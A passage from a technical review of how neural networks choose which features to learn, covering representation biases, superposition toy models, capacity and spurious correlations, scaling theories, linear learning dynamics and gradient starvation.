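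Accuracy also varied. The datasets were so small that networks learned the hardest feature reliably only when the other three were linear. In the harder mixtures, that feature's share may be low partly because the network failed to learn it.

### Ten thousand features of a vision model

These networks are tiny, and their designers chose the features. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) instead extracts features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It uses dictionary learning, which finds a set of directions that can be combined to rebuild a layer's activations. The dictionary has 10,000 features, about five times the number of units in the layer.

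They measured a feature's complexity by how late in the network a linear probe could read it:

K = 1 − (1/n) × (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ).

Here *n* is the number of layers and Iₗ is the information about the feature that a linear probe can extract from layer *l*. With ten layers and information scaled from 0 to 1, a feature that is fully readable at every layer has K = 0, and one that is fully readable at the last layer but not at all before it has K = 0.9. The simplest features included sky, sea, lines and watermarks, and the most complex included whiskers and insect legs.

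Simple features reached the final layer mainly through residual connections, which copy a layer's output forward, while the network built up complex ones gradually. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) found a similar progression in vision transformers, where neurons in early layers responded mostly to colours and patterns and those in the last layer mostly to objects and places.

Fel and colleagues also averaged each feature's decodability over the 90 passes through the training data. More complex features generally became decodable later, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between complexity and timing. In a linear fit, complexity as they measure it therefore explains only about a quarter of the variation in timing.

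The researchers measured how much the network used each feature by calculating the feature's average contribution to the network's score for a class. After the first pass, important features were no simpler than others. By the end of training, the network relied mostly on simple features.

The average complexity of all features rose quickly and then levelled off, but the complexity of the most important 1% fell, meaning that they became readable at earlier layers. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, with the most important features settling near the input.

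The fall has two other possible explanations. The researchers extracted a new set of features after each pass, so the top 1% at the end need not be the same features as at the start, and the network may have switched to simpler ones. The complexity measure also assumes that each layer makes features as easy as possible for a linear probe to read. Fel and colleagues say this assumption clearly fails early in training, when the measure would therefore make some features look more complex than they are.

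### What principal components leave out

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, and researchers often keep only the first few to simplify or plot a layer. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two components of the basic network, its accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the parity. Accuracy on the parity rose above chance only when they kept at least four. In plots of networks trained with one easy feature, the parity separated along the third component. Each additional easy feature moved this separation one component later, so with four easy features it appeared only in the sixth.

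*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that 2 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, hold 90% of the variance after an early layer, but keeping only those two ruins the model's predictions. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that keeping only the top 32 directions of the final layer raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 29.3 to 269. In a steering test, shifting activations along the eight directions of highest variance changed the output only about a fifth as much as shifting them along eight random directions.

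These results go further than the toy experiments, where the high-variance feature still controlled one of the outputs. In a language model, high-variance directions may have very little effect on the output.

Sparse autoencoders may have a related problem. They rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Lampinen and colleagues expected them to favour high-variance features and neglect others that matter, because training penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that one component held 93–94% of the variance in two layers of the language model Pythia-1.4B. Training around that component raised the overlap between separate runs' top 50 features from 14% to 68% in one layer and from 8% to 92% in the other. In the final layer, where the component held only 11% of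 the variance, the overlap was already 96%. Fel and colleagues' dictionary was also trained to rebuild activations, so its 10,000 features may underrepresent low-variance ones.

### Comparing two networks

The same bias affects comparisons between networks. Two networks that each compute two parities can look less similar to each other than to a network that computes only linear features. Lampinen and colleagues got similar results with cosine distance, which is less sensitive to variance than the usual Euclidean distance, so changing the metric may not solve the problem.

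*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proved more generally that two-layer linear networks can represent inputs similarly but compute different functions, or compute the same function with different representations. Robustness to noise in the weights forces the representation to match the task, but good generalization and robustness to noise in the inputs do not.

This also affects neuroscience, where researchers often judge a model of the brain by how well its activations predict neural recordings. They commonly set the upper limit on this score at how well one person's recordings predict another's. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues point out that two brains could compute the same hard feature in incompatible ways. Researchers would then treat the activity that one brain's recordings fail to predict in the other's as noise, even though both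 brains depend on that feature.

### Which conclusions survive

The word "bias" is debatable, because easy and hard features require different computations and there is no obvious reason why they should occupy equal shares of the activations. Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this objection, but reply that the inferences researchers draw from the activations will be biased either way.

The shares also affect later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of their finished networks, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on the two features about equally when both were weak predictors, but increasingly favoured the easy one as both became more predictive. This result counts against the agreement reading but is consistent with the covariance reading, because the easy feature reaches the new classifier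 at a larger amplitude.

Bakhtiari (2024) extended this experiment in a response to the paper, training a classifier with both features highly predictive and testing it with both weakly predictive. The classifier's answers shifted towards the class associated with the easy feature being absent, as if it had become a detector for that one feature. Bakhtiari reports a similar bias in people judging noisy patterns of motion.

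Interventions provide better evidence that a network uses a feature than probes or variance do. In the basic network, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between inputs with and without a feature, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. They could flip every answer about the easy feature without changing any about the parity. They could also flip every answer about the parity without changing any about the easy feature, unless the change to the activations was extremely large. Flipping the parity answers took a smaller change. The 5% of the variance that the parity accounted for was therefore enough to control its output completely.

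However, an intervention tests only the directions researchers choose, and they often find these with probes or principal components. Strongly changing one feature can also hide the effect of another, so that only one seems to matter. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) illustrates why the choice of target matters. In recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks, disrupting certain combinations of units impaired one task but not another, although analysing the units individually had not revealed this division.

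A failed linear probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Representation biases* gives the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data that stay encrypted. A linear probe could fail to find the data at every step, even though the calculation depends on them. Trained networks are unlikely to work this way, because such schemes are too slow for many practical uses, but the schemes prove that a computation doesn't need readable intermediate steps.

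The most reliable 2020 findings are those based on the networks' outputs, including Shah and colleagues' scrambling tests and the preference for a linear feature over a more predictive XOR feature. The Trifeature results show which features were easier to read from the networks after training, but not how much the networks relied on each.

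## How does a network's capacity affect which features it learns?

Shah and colleagues' networks ignored features that they had the capacity to learn, but in other experiments capacity affected which features networks learned. A layer can have too few dimensions to hold every useful feature, and a network can be too small for training to find the computation that a hard feature requires. A network with far more parameters than a task needs can memorise the examples that a shortcut gets wrong and keep using the shortcut.

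### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The input *x* has *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

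Here *h* has only *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores feature *i*. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back out, and *b* is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimises the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature *i* costs.

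Features stored at right angles don't affect each other, but *m* dimensions have room for only *m* such directions. Any further feature must overlap with others, so that its presence changes their reconstructed values. Without the ReLU, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and it shrinks as the network stores more of them at full length. The second is the loss from interference between overlapping features. In this linear version, storing an extra feature never reduces the first sum by more than it increases the second, so the network keeps the *m* most important features and drops the rest.

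The ReLU lets the network store more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. If two features are stored in opposite directions, a feature that appears alone pushes the other's output below zero, and the ReLU resets it to zero. Errors remain only when both features are present, which rarely happens if they are sparse. With five features and two dimensions, their network stored only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored the top four as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

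### How the network divides its dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all the features, including *i*. Capacity is 1 for a feature that overlaps with no other and 0 for a feature that the network doesn't store. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. For example, three directions of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle have dot products of −½ with each other, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, and the three add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

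If training has found the lowest possible loss, any two features with capacities strictly between 0 and 1 must have the same marginal benefit, meaning that a little extra capacity would reduce the loss equally for either one. Otherwise, moving capacity from the feature with the lower benefit to the one with the higher benefit would reduce the total loss further. A feature can have a higher marginal benefit than these only if it already has a full dimension (a capacity of 1), and a lower one only if it has no capacity.

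This argument assumes diminishing returns to capacity. If returns increase instead, the network does better by giving one feature a full dimension and dropping the other.

Scherlis and colleagues use a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has to compute y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where xᵢ is the value of feature *i* and vᵢ is its importance. Each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of the features, and the output is the sum of these squares. Suppose the network has only two hidden units for three features, A, B and C, with importances 2, 1 and 1. Each feature is present in 20% of examples, and its values when present are spread evenly around zero.

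In the best solution, A has one unit to itself, and B and C share the other. A has a capacity of 1, and B and C have ½ each. Squaring a sum of B and C produces the required square of each, plus an unwanted product that is nonzero only when both are present, in 4% of examples. Extra capacity would reduce the loss at a rate of 8 for A and 5.12 for B or C, but A's capacity is already at its maximum of one full dimension.

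The outcome depends on A's importance. With B and C fixed at 1, the formulas give these capacities:

| Importance of A | Capacity of A | Capacity of B and of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.6 or more | 1 | 0.5 |

The boundaries depend on the kurtosis *k*, which is the average of *x*⁴ when a feature has mean 0 and variance 1. Sparser features have a higher kurtosis. For the features in this example, *k* is 1.8 divided by the fraction of examples in which they are present, which gives 9. With three features and two dimensions, A has a full dimension once its importance reaches 2(*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1), and it drops out when its importance is 2/(*k* − 1) or below. If the features are present in more than 60% of examples, *k* is below 3 and sharing dimensions no longer helps. A then takes one dimension, either B or C takes the other, and the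 remaining feature drops out.

The boundaries also depend on the network. Scherlis and colleagues tested two models with six features and three dimensions. In Elhage and colleagues' model, a feature sometimes shared a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others, but this did not happen in Scherlis and colleagues' own model.

Networks don't always learn the most common features either. In a small informal replication, *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, Jain (2024) gave the five features different sparsities. The networks never stored all five, and they dropped the most common ones when the features were equally important. A commenter on the post suggested that common features take up more room because they interfere with the others more often.

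### Importance and difficulty

In both toy models, all the features are equally hard to extract, because each is a separate input number that the network only has to copy or square. The experimenters vary how much each feature matters and how often it occurs. Their results can explain why a low-capacity network drops a minor feature, but not why a network would favour a linear feature over a more predictive XOR feature.

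Scherlis and colleagues' results fit the correlation-strength view well. In their model, the covariance between the target and the square of feature *i* is vᵢ(*k* − 1), so ranking features by importance is the same as ranking them by covariance. When difficulty is equal, a feature with higher covariance gets at least as much capacity as one with lower covariance. Sparsity determines whether the weaker features share a dimension or are not represented at all.

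However, each feature in the toy models has its own output or makes its own contribution to *y*, so storing one never makes another useless. In a classifier whose features predict the same label, the network would still use its capacity where it reduced the loss most, but a feature's importance would depend on what the network had already learned.

### Width as a search for hard features

Extra dimensions don't help a network that can't compute the feature. A single linear layer can't compute XOR, because no straight line separates the inputs with different answers. A hidden layer with two units can, but for parities of more bits the difficulty is finding the right weights. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that have to learn the parity of *k* bits out of *n* without knowing which bits matter. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there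 are 19,600 possible sets of bits. A few dozen examples are enough to identify the right set but, as with Hermann and Lampinen's XOR, the gradient provides very little information about which set it is.

Edelman and colleagues prove that, for at least some parities, training fails unless

parameters × training steps × examples > ½ × (number of possible sets) × (chance of success)

The inequality leaves out logarithmic factors and assumes small worst-case errors in the gradients. A network with few parameters can compensate with more data or longer training, or it may succeed only occasionally. Meeting the inequality is necessary for success but doesn't guarantee it.

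Width helps because each hidden unit starts with different random weights, so a wide network has many different starting points. In one version of the analysis, each unit starts with connections to *s* of the *n* input bits, chosen at random. If those include all *k* relevant bits, the unit can detect them from about *s*ᵏ⁻¹ examples instead of *n*ᵏ⁻¹, ignoring constant factors. For *n* = 100, *k* = 4 and *s* = 25, only about one unit in 310 is connected to all the relevant bits, but it needs about 1/64 as many examples. A network with ten units will probably have no such unit, while one with several thousand will probably have several.

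To test this, Edelman and colleagues trained networks about 200,000 times, using 10 to 100,000 hidden units and datasets of 100 to 1 million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and took fewer training steps, and extra width never hurt. When there was barely enough data, training took much longer, and some networks fitted their training examples long before they could predict new ones. In narrower networks, increasing the dataset size sometimes made success less likely over part of the range. Width also helped almost consistently on 16 classification tasks with real tabular data, although Edelman and colleagues call those tests preliminary.

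The search works only if the hidden units' weights change substantially during training. A network whose weights stay close to their starting values needs on the order of *n*ᵏ examples to learn the parity, no matter how wide it is.

Widening a network can make a hard feature easier to find, but the network may still not use it if an easier feature is available. The parity experiments had no easier feature. When Shah and colleagues trained networks on data that did include one, the networks didn't use the complex features even with 2,000 hidden units. Greater depth doesn't reliably help either, since Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks relied more on shortcuts.

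### Memorising the exceptions to a shortcut

Large networks can usually fit every training example, including the exceptions to a shortcut. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested how this affects the features the networks use. In the CelebA dataset, networks classified people in photographs as blonde or not blonde, and hair color was correlated with gender. In Waterbirds, they classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and most birds appeared against a matching background.

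Each dataset has four groups, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues measured the worst-group error, the error rate in the group the model classifies least accurately. They also reweighted the training examples so that each group had equal total weight. For example, a mistake on a waterbird on land increased the training loss much more than a mistake on a waterbird on water.

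The CelebA experiment varied the width of a ResNet. The Waterbirds experiment passed the outputs of a fixed ResNet through a layer of random weights and trained only a linear classifier on top, varying the number of random units from 1 to 10,000. Another experiment used the same kind of classifier on a new synthetic dataset.

| Dataset | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, large models |
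|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% |

Larger models had lower average error on all three datasets, but their worst-group error was higher. The best small models couldn't fit all the training examples. On CelebA, for instance, the narrowest network had a worst-group training error of 12.4%. The large models fitted every training example but misclassified many new ones from the smallest groups.

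Sagawa and colleagues propose that large models favour solutions that require memorising fewer examples. In the synthetic dataset of 3,000 examples, the shortcut matches the label 90% of the time, so a model that uses it has to memorise about 300 exceptions. The core feature consists of 100 very noisy numbers whose average falls on the wrong side of zero about 16% of the time, so a model that uses only this feature has to memorise about 480 examples. If the shortcut matched the label only half the time, a model that used it would have to memorise 1,500 exceptions, more than the core feature requires. With groups balanced in this way, large models did have a lower worst-group error than small ones.

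Extra capacity can provably increase a linear model's worst-group error, which is its error on the group of examples it predicts least accurately. In this result, the capacity comes from noise inputs, which let the model fit one example without affecting its other predictions. Training favours the smallest weights that fit the data, and each memorised example makes the weights larger, so training favours a shortcut that leaves few examples to memorise. When the shortcut is almost noise-free and holds for at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, a model with enough noise inputs has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds. Without noise inputs, the error can be below a quarter.

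The synthetic experiment can be explained without any difference in difficulty. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two features as equally easy to learn, and the shortcut is more predictive. It matches the label 90% of the time, while the best guess from the core numbers matches it about 84% of the time, which gives correlations of 0.8 and 0.68. Reweighting gives the examples where the shortcut fails as much total weight as those where it holds, which reduces its correlation to zero. Small models follow the reweighted correlations. But reweighting has little effect once a model fits every training example, and in the linear case training approaches the same classifier with or without it. Large models therefore behave as the correlation-strength view predicts from the original data. The photographs are harder to interpret because hair colour and gender, or a bird and its background, may also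 differ in difficulty.

Based on this explanation, Sagawa and colleagues tried to lower the worst-group error by discarding examples from the larger groups until all four groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, well below the small network's 25.6%. The two networks had about the same average error.

The finding that larger models do worse applies to reweighted training. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) makes the same distinction and analyses ordinary training mathematically. To measure reliance on a shortcut, it replaces the core part of the input and calculates how much the model's output still covaries with the original label. It proves a trade-off between this covariance and test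 loss, so relying on a shortcut can improve predictions on data from the same source as the training data.

A large network with high worst-group error may still have learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that retraining only the last layer is enough to make a network robust to spurious correlations, which would be impossible if the earlier layers had discarded the core feature.

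### Adding skills in order of frequency

Language models have to learn a huge number of things, some useful far more often than others. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this explains why larger models make steadily better predictions. It divides what a network learns into separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first.

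Under the model's assumptions, the *k*th quantum is useful for a fraction of examples proportional to *k*^−(α+1), and each quantum takes up the same number of parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore doubles the number of quanta the network can learn. The loss that further learning could eliminate comes from examples that need quanta the network hasn't learned. After the network has learned *n* quanta, this loss is proportional to *n*^−α, so with α = 0.4, doubling the network's size reduces it by about 24%.

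Michaud and colleagues trained networks on a dataset with 500 separate parity tasks. Each input has 500 control bits, one of which is on, and 100 task bits. The label is the parity of three task bits, and the control bit that is on determines which three. The most common task appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. Wider networks and networks trained on more examples learned more of the tasks, roughly from most to least common. The average loss fell smoothly even though performance on individual tasks improved abruptly.

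This experiment also holds difficulty constant, since all 500 tasks are three-bit parities. It shows that frequency can then determine the order in which a network learns them. The narrow networks did not necessarily run out of capacity. Edelman and colleagues found that wider networks learn parities faster, so the wider networks here may have learned more tasks in the fixed training time because they learned each one sooner. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats parameters only as storage, although larger networks also learn more efficiently from the same data.

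The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. If each prediction depended on a single quantum, it should improve suddenly at a particular model size. Most instead improved gradually over several sizes, which could mean that they depend on many quanta or that learning isn't divided into separate skills.

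They also tried to find the quanta by grouping 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions according to which weights each would change in training. Group sizes fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but supports it only weakly.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, reports that the quantization model accurately predicts the effect of network size but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. In the quantization model, the time needed to learn the *n*th skill grows as *n*^(α+1). The paper proposes the Domino model, in which this time grows only in proportion to *n* when training uses an adaptive optimizer. The Domino model fits published results on the effect of training steps better, but the paper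 doesn't claim that it fully describes how models improve with scale.

### What extra width does in language models

A wider network could store features that a narrower one leaves out, or it could store the same features with less interference. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, compared these possibilities using a model based on that of Elhage and colleagues. They gave features different frequencies and controlled superposition by changing whether training pulled the length of each feature's vector towards 0 or towards 1.

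With weak superposition, the network stored only the most frequent features, and its loss was close to the value expected from the features it left out. Wider networks had lower loss because they stored more features, added in order of frequency. Liu and colleagues point out that this gives the same results as models based on discrete skills, such as the one by Michaud and colleagues.

With strong superposition, the network stored all the features at once, and its loss came from their overlap. When many directions share *m* dimensions, their squared overlap is about 1/*m* even in the best arrangement, or about 0.001 for 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions. The loss also fell in proportion to 1/*m*, whether feature frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line. The most frequent features still overlapped less than rarer ones, and if frequencies were very uneven, the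 rare features' overlaps could determine how fast the loss fell.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature, and measured the overlap between the directions that the final layer uses to predict tokens. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/*m*. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as *m*^−0.91, close to the predicted exponent of −1.

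If this account is right, a language model stores even rare features, though less cleanly than common ones, and doesn't usually leave a feature out for lack of dimensions. Every increase in width would then reduce interference a little, which would explain gradual improvement on individual predictions without a hidden sequence of separate skills.

However, this evidence is indirect. Tokens are only the simplest features a language model might use, and the overlap measurements cover only the final layer. The larger models were also deeper, so width alone may not explain their lower loss. Liu and colleagues assume that the benefits of depth follow a similar pattern, but they didn't measure the effect of depth separately.

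Liu and colleagues' toy model also leaves out the transformer layers, which compute features from the text before the final layer uses them. A language model could therefore have room to represent a feature but still fail to compute it. The researchers expect this limit on computation to matter more in models with over 70 billion parameters, where developers have mainly added depth.

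## Why would correlation strength set the order of learning?

In Scherlis and colleagues' toy model, where every feature is equally easy to extract, a feature's covariance with the target determines how much capacity it gets. Covariance also appears in the exact equation for how fast a network without nonlinear steps learns a feature, and that equation has no separate term for difficulty. This is the best theoretical argument for the correlation-strength view, although it favours the covariance reading over the agreement reading.

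### The learning curve of one feature

The equation comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013). A linear network with two layers of weights can compute only functions that a single layer can, but it learns them differently because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the other.

Suppose a feature has the value *x*, with an average of zero, and reaches the output through one hidden unit. The first weight is w₁ and the second is w₂, so the output is *ax*, where a = w₁w₂. Training minimises half the average squared difference between *ax* and the label *y*. Only two properties of the data matter: *s*, the average of *xy*, which is the feature's covariance with the label, and λ, the average of *x*², which is its variance in the input. With small training steps, the weights change at the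 rates

τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − λa)

τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − λa)

where τ sets the time scale and is longer for a lower learning rate. If the weights start equal, they stay equal, and their product follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − λa).

Growth stops when *a* reaches s/λ, the best weight for predicting *y* from *x*. The factor *a* outside the bracket makes the start slow, because each weight receives almost no gradient while the other is close to zero. The curve is therefore S-shaped, with a long plateau, a rapid rise and a levelling off. From a starting value a₀, the feature reaches half its final weight at

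t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/(λa₀) − 1).

The logarithm changes slowly, so the time depends mostly on *s*. Doubling the covariance roughly halves it.

Saxe and colleagues solved the equation for whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The version with λ follows from their more general equation. If λ and the label's variance are both 1, *s* is the feature's correlation with the label, and the network learns features in order of that correlation, as the agreement reading predicts.

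The solution also describes networks with many outputs. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives the example of a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The distinction between animals and plants accounts for more of the data than the distinction between birds and fish, so the network learns it sooner. Partway through training, the network starts to predict that salmon can fly, because it has learned that salmon and canaries are both animals but not yet how they differ. The error disappears as training continues.

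In simulations, linear networks that started from small random weights closely followed the predicted curves. So did a nonlinear network trained on the same task, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task. With whitened inputs, a hidden layer too narrow for every association keeps only the strongest, much as in Elhage and colleagues' linear model, so strength determines which associations the network learns as well as their order.

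### The effect of depth

Stronger features are not learned sooner in every network. With only one layer of weights, the equation for a feature's weight *b* is

τ db/dt = s − λb.

Starting from zero, *b* reaches half its final value at about 0.69τ/λ. This time doesn't depend on *s*, so a stronger correlation gives the feature a larger final weight, but the network doesn't get halfway there any sooner. Saxe and colleagues make the same comparison for whitened inputs and find that a one-layer network learns all its features at nearly the same time.

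The difference comes from the small starting weights in the two-layer network. Growth in one layer's weight speeds up growth in the other's, so the advantage of a feature with higher covariance compounds. The order of learning therefore depends on the network and its starting weights as well as on the data.

### A weakly correlated feature can come first

According to the equation, a network can also learn the less correlated feature first. Suppose A and B are continuous features that are uncorrelated with each other. A has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and an amplitude (standard deviation) of 1. B has a correlation of 0.4 with the label. Each feature has its own hidden unit, so that neither affects the other's learning curve. All the weights *a* start at 0.001.

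| Feature | Correlation | Amplitude | Covariance *s* | Variance λ | Final weight | Time to half of final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 4.2τ |
| B, small | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 7.5τ |
| B, medium | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.2 | 3.3τ |
| B, large | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 | 16 | 0.1 | 1.4τ |

When B has the same amplitude as A, the network learns A first, as A's stronger correlation suggests. When B is four times as large, it has twice A's covariance and the network learns it three times as fast, even though B predicts the label less well. This order fits the covariance reading but not the agreement reading.

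A feature's effect on the output is its weight multiplied by its amplitude, so neither correlation nor covariance alone measures how much the network relies on it at a given moment. At 2τ, the large version of B has an effect of 0.34 and A has an effect of 0.02, so a network that stopped training here would depend almost entirely on B. By 8τ, both weights are at their best values, and B's effect is 0.4 while A's is 0.8. The network now relies twice as much on A, which it learned second. In this example, we can use learning speed to predict which feature dominates early, but not which one dominates at the end.

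### When one feature makes another redundant

The order of learning matters much more when features carry the same information. If A and B have covariance *c* with each other, A's equation becomes

τ da_A/dt = 2a_A(s_A − λ_A a_A − c a_B).

When features A and B both predict the label, learning B reduces the error left for A to correct. Suppose both match a −1/+1 label perfectly, but A appears in the input as −1 or +1 and B as −4 or +4. B's weight then grows at four times A's relative rate, so by the time A's weight has doubled, B's has grown sixteenfold. If both weights start at 0.001, A's reaches only about 0.004 by the end of training, and B supplies 99.6% of the output.

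Both features have a correlation of 1 with the label, so if only agreement with the label mattered, the network would prefer neither. Covariance with the label does predict which feature it prefers. A difference in amplitude alone has produced an almost total preference, even though both features required the same computation. Amplitude differences could therefore explain some of the strong preferences seen in experiments with several perfectly predictive features.

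### How a strong feature starves the others

The equations so far assume squared error. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin *m* is the network's output multiplied by the −1/+1 label. An example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). This factor is 0.5 when the output favors neither class (*m* = 0) and 0.0067 when it strongly favors the correct one (*m* = 5). If one feature is strong enough to raise the margin from 0 to 5, the example's training signal therefore falls to about 1/75 of its starting value for all of its features.

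Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. Their simplified dataset has one feature in every example and another in only some. Learning the common feature quickly reduces the loss on all examples, including those with the rare feature, so the network learns the rare feature more slowly.

*Gradient Starvation* turned this into a more general theory. The matrix behind its definition of strength, Φ, has one row for each training example, containing the derivatives of the network's output with respect to every weight. Pezeshki and colleagues multiply each row by that example's label and factor the result:

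YΦ = USVᵀ

Each row of Vᵀ is a feature, defined as a direction in the space of the network's weights. The corresponding column of U gives the feature's weight in each example. If that weight is positive in every example, the feature correlates perfectly with the label. The diagonal of S contains the features' strengths.

One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. In their main theorem, Pezeshki and colleagues prove that strengthening the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when the two are slightly coupled, meaning that they appear in some of the same examples. The proof assumes two classes, a penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights. They illustrated the theorem with two data points and two features. When they kept one feature's strength at 2 and raised the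 other's from 2 to 6, the trained network responded more to the stronger feature and less to the weaker one.

### What counts as strength

Hermann and colleagues object that this measure mixes predictivity with availability, which is easiest to see with features that are present in only some examples. If a feature has size *A* in *N* examples and doesn't overlap with anything else, its strength is *A*√*N*. A feature of size 1 in 900 examples therefore has the same strength, 30, as a feature of size 3 in 100 examples, even though the first can help to predict nine times as many labels and the second is larger and so easier to use.

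For features present in every example, however, strength by itself does not measure correlation with the label. The labels enter the definition only by changing the signs of whole rows, which leaves the strengths unchanged. A feature that appears as −*A* or +*A* in all *n* examples therefore has a strength of *A*√*n* whether its sign matches every label or is random. Its agreement with the label appears only in U, so a theory of which features the network learns has to use U as well as strength. Together they play much the same role as covariance in the linear network, which also combines amplitude and agreement.

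### Can training prevent starvation?

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the theory on two crescents of points, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift let a straight line separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Longer training, dropout and other standard methods didn't restore the curved boundary.

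The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights. A network can reduce its loss on an example either by making more confident predictions from a feature it already uses or by learning another feature, and the penalty discourages the first. In the simplified theory, the penalty stops features from affecting each other's learning. It also restored the curved boundary.

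In a harder task, networks had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in images coloured red or green. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label more often in training, 80–90% of the time, but only 10% of the time in the test images.

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 68.4% |
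| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.0% |

The network still learned colour when trained with spectral decoupling. On coloured images with no digit, networks trained with and without the penalty both relied on colour and scored 9.4%. But the network with the penalty was much less confident on these images, so when a digit was present, its shape could outweigh the colour. The researchers caution that they chose the penalty's settings using the test images, which wouldn't be possible in most real tasks.

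The results support the idea that a network can neglect a useful feature because another has already reduced the loss. They don't show why colour came first. Colour was probably easier to extract than shape, but it was also the better predictor in training, so colour would be expected to come first under the agreement reading too.

### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

A more recent account uses the neural tangent kernel, a function of two examples that describes how a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In extremely wide networks, the kernel barely changes during training. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the data that the kernel rescales without changing their shape, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. When such a network is trained with squared error, its remaining error along each eigenfunction shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional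 to the eigenvalue.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, define a feature as an eigenfunction of this kernel and analyse linear networks. Their data form clusters, and the clusters of examples with the shortcut hold most of the data. For instance, a cluster might consist of waterbirds on water. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, a cluster that contains a share *q* of the data and has its centre at distance *M* from zero gives a feature with

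eigenvalue = V + qM²

final weight = qM / (V + qM²)

where *V* is the average variance within the clusters. The weight is negative for clusters in the −1 class.

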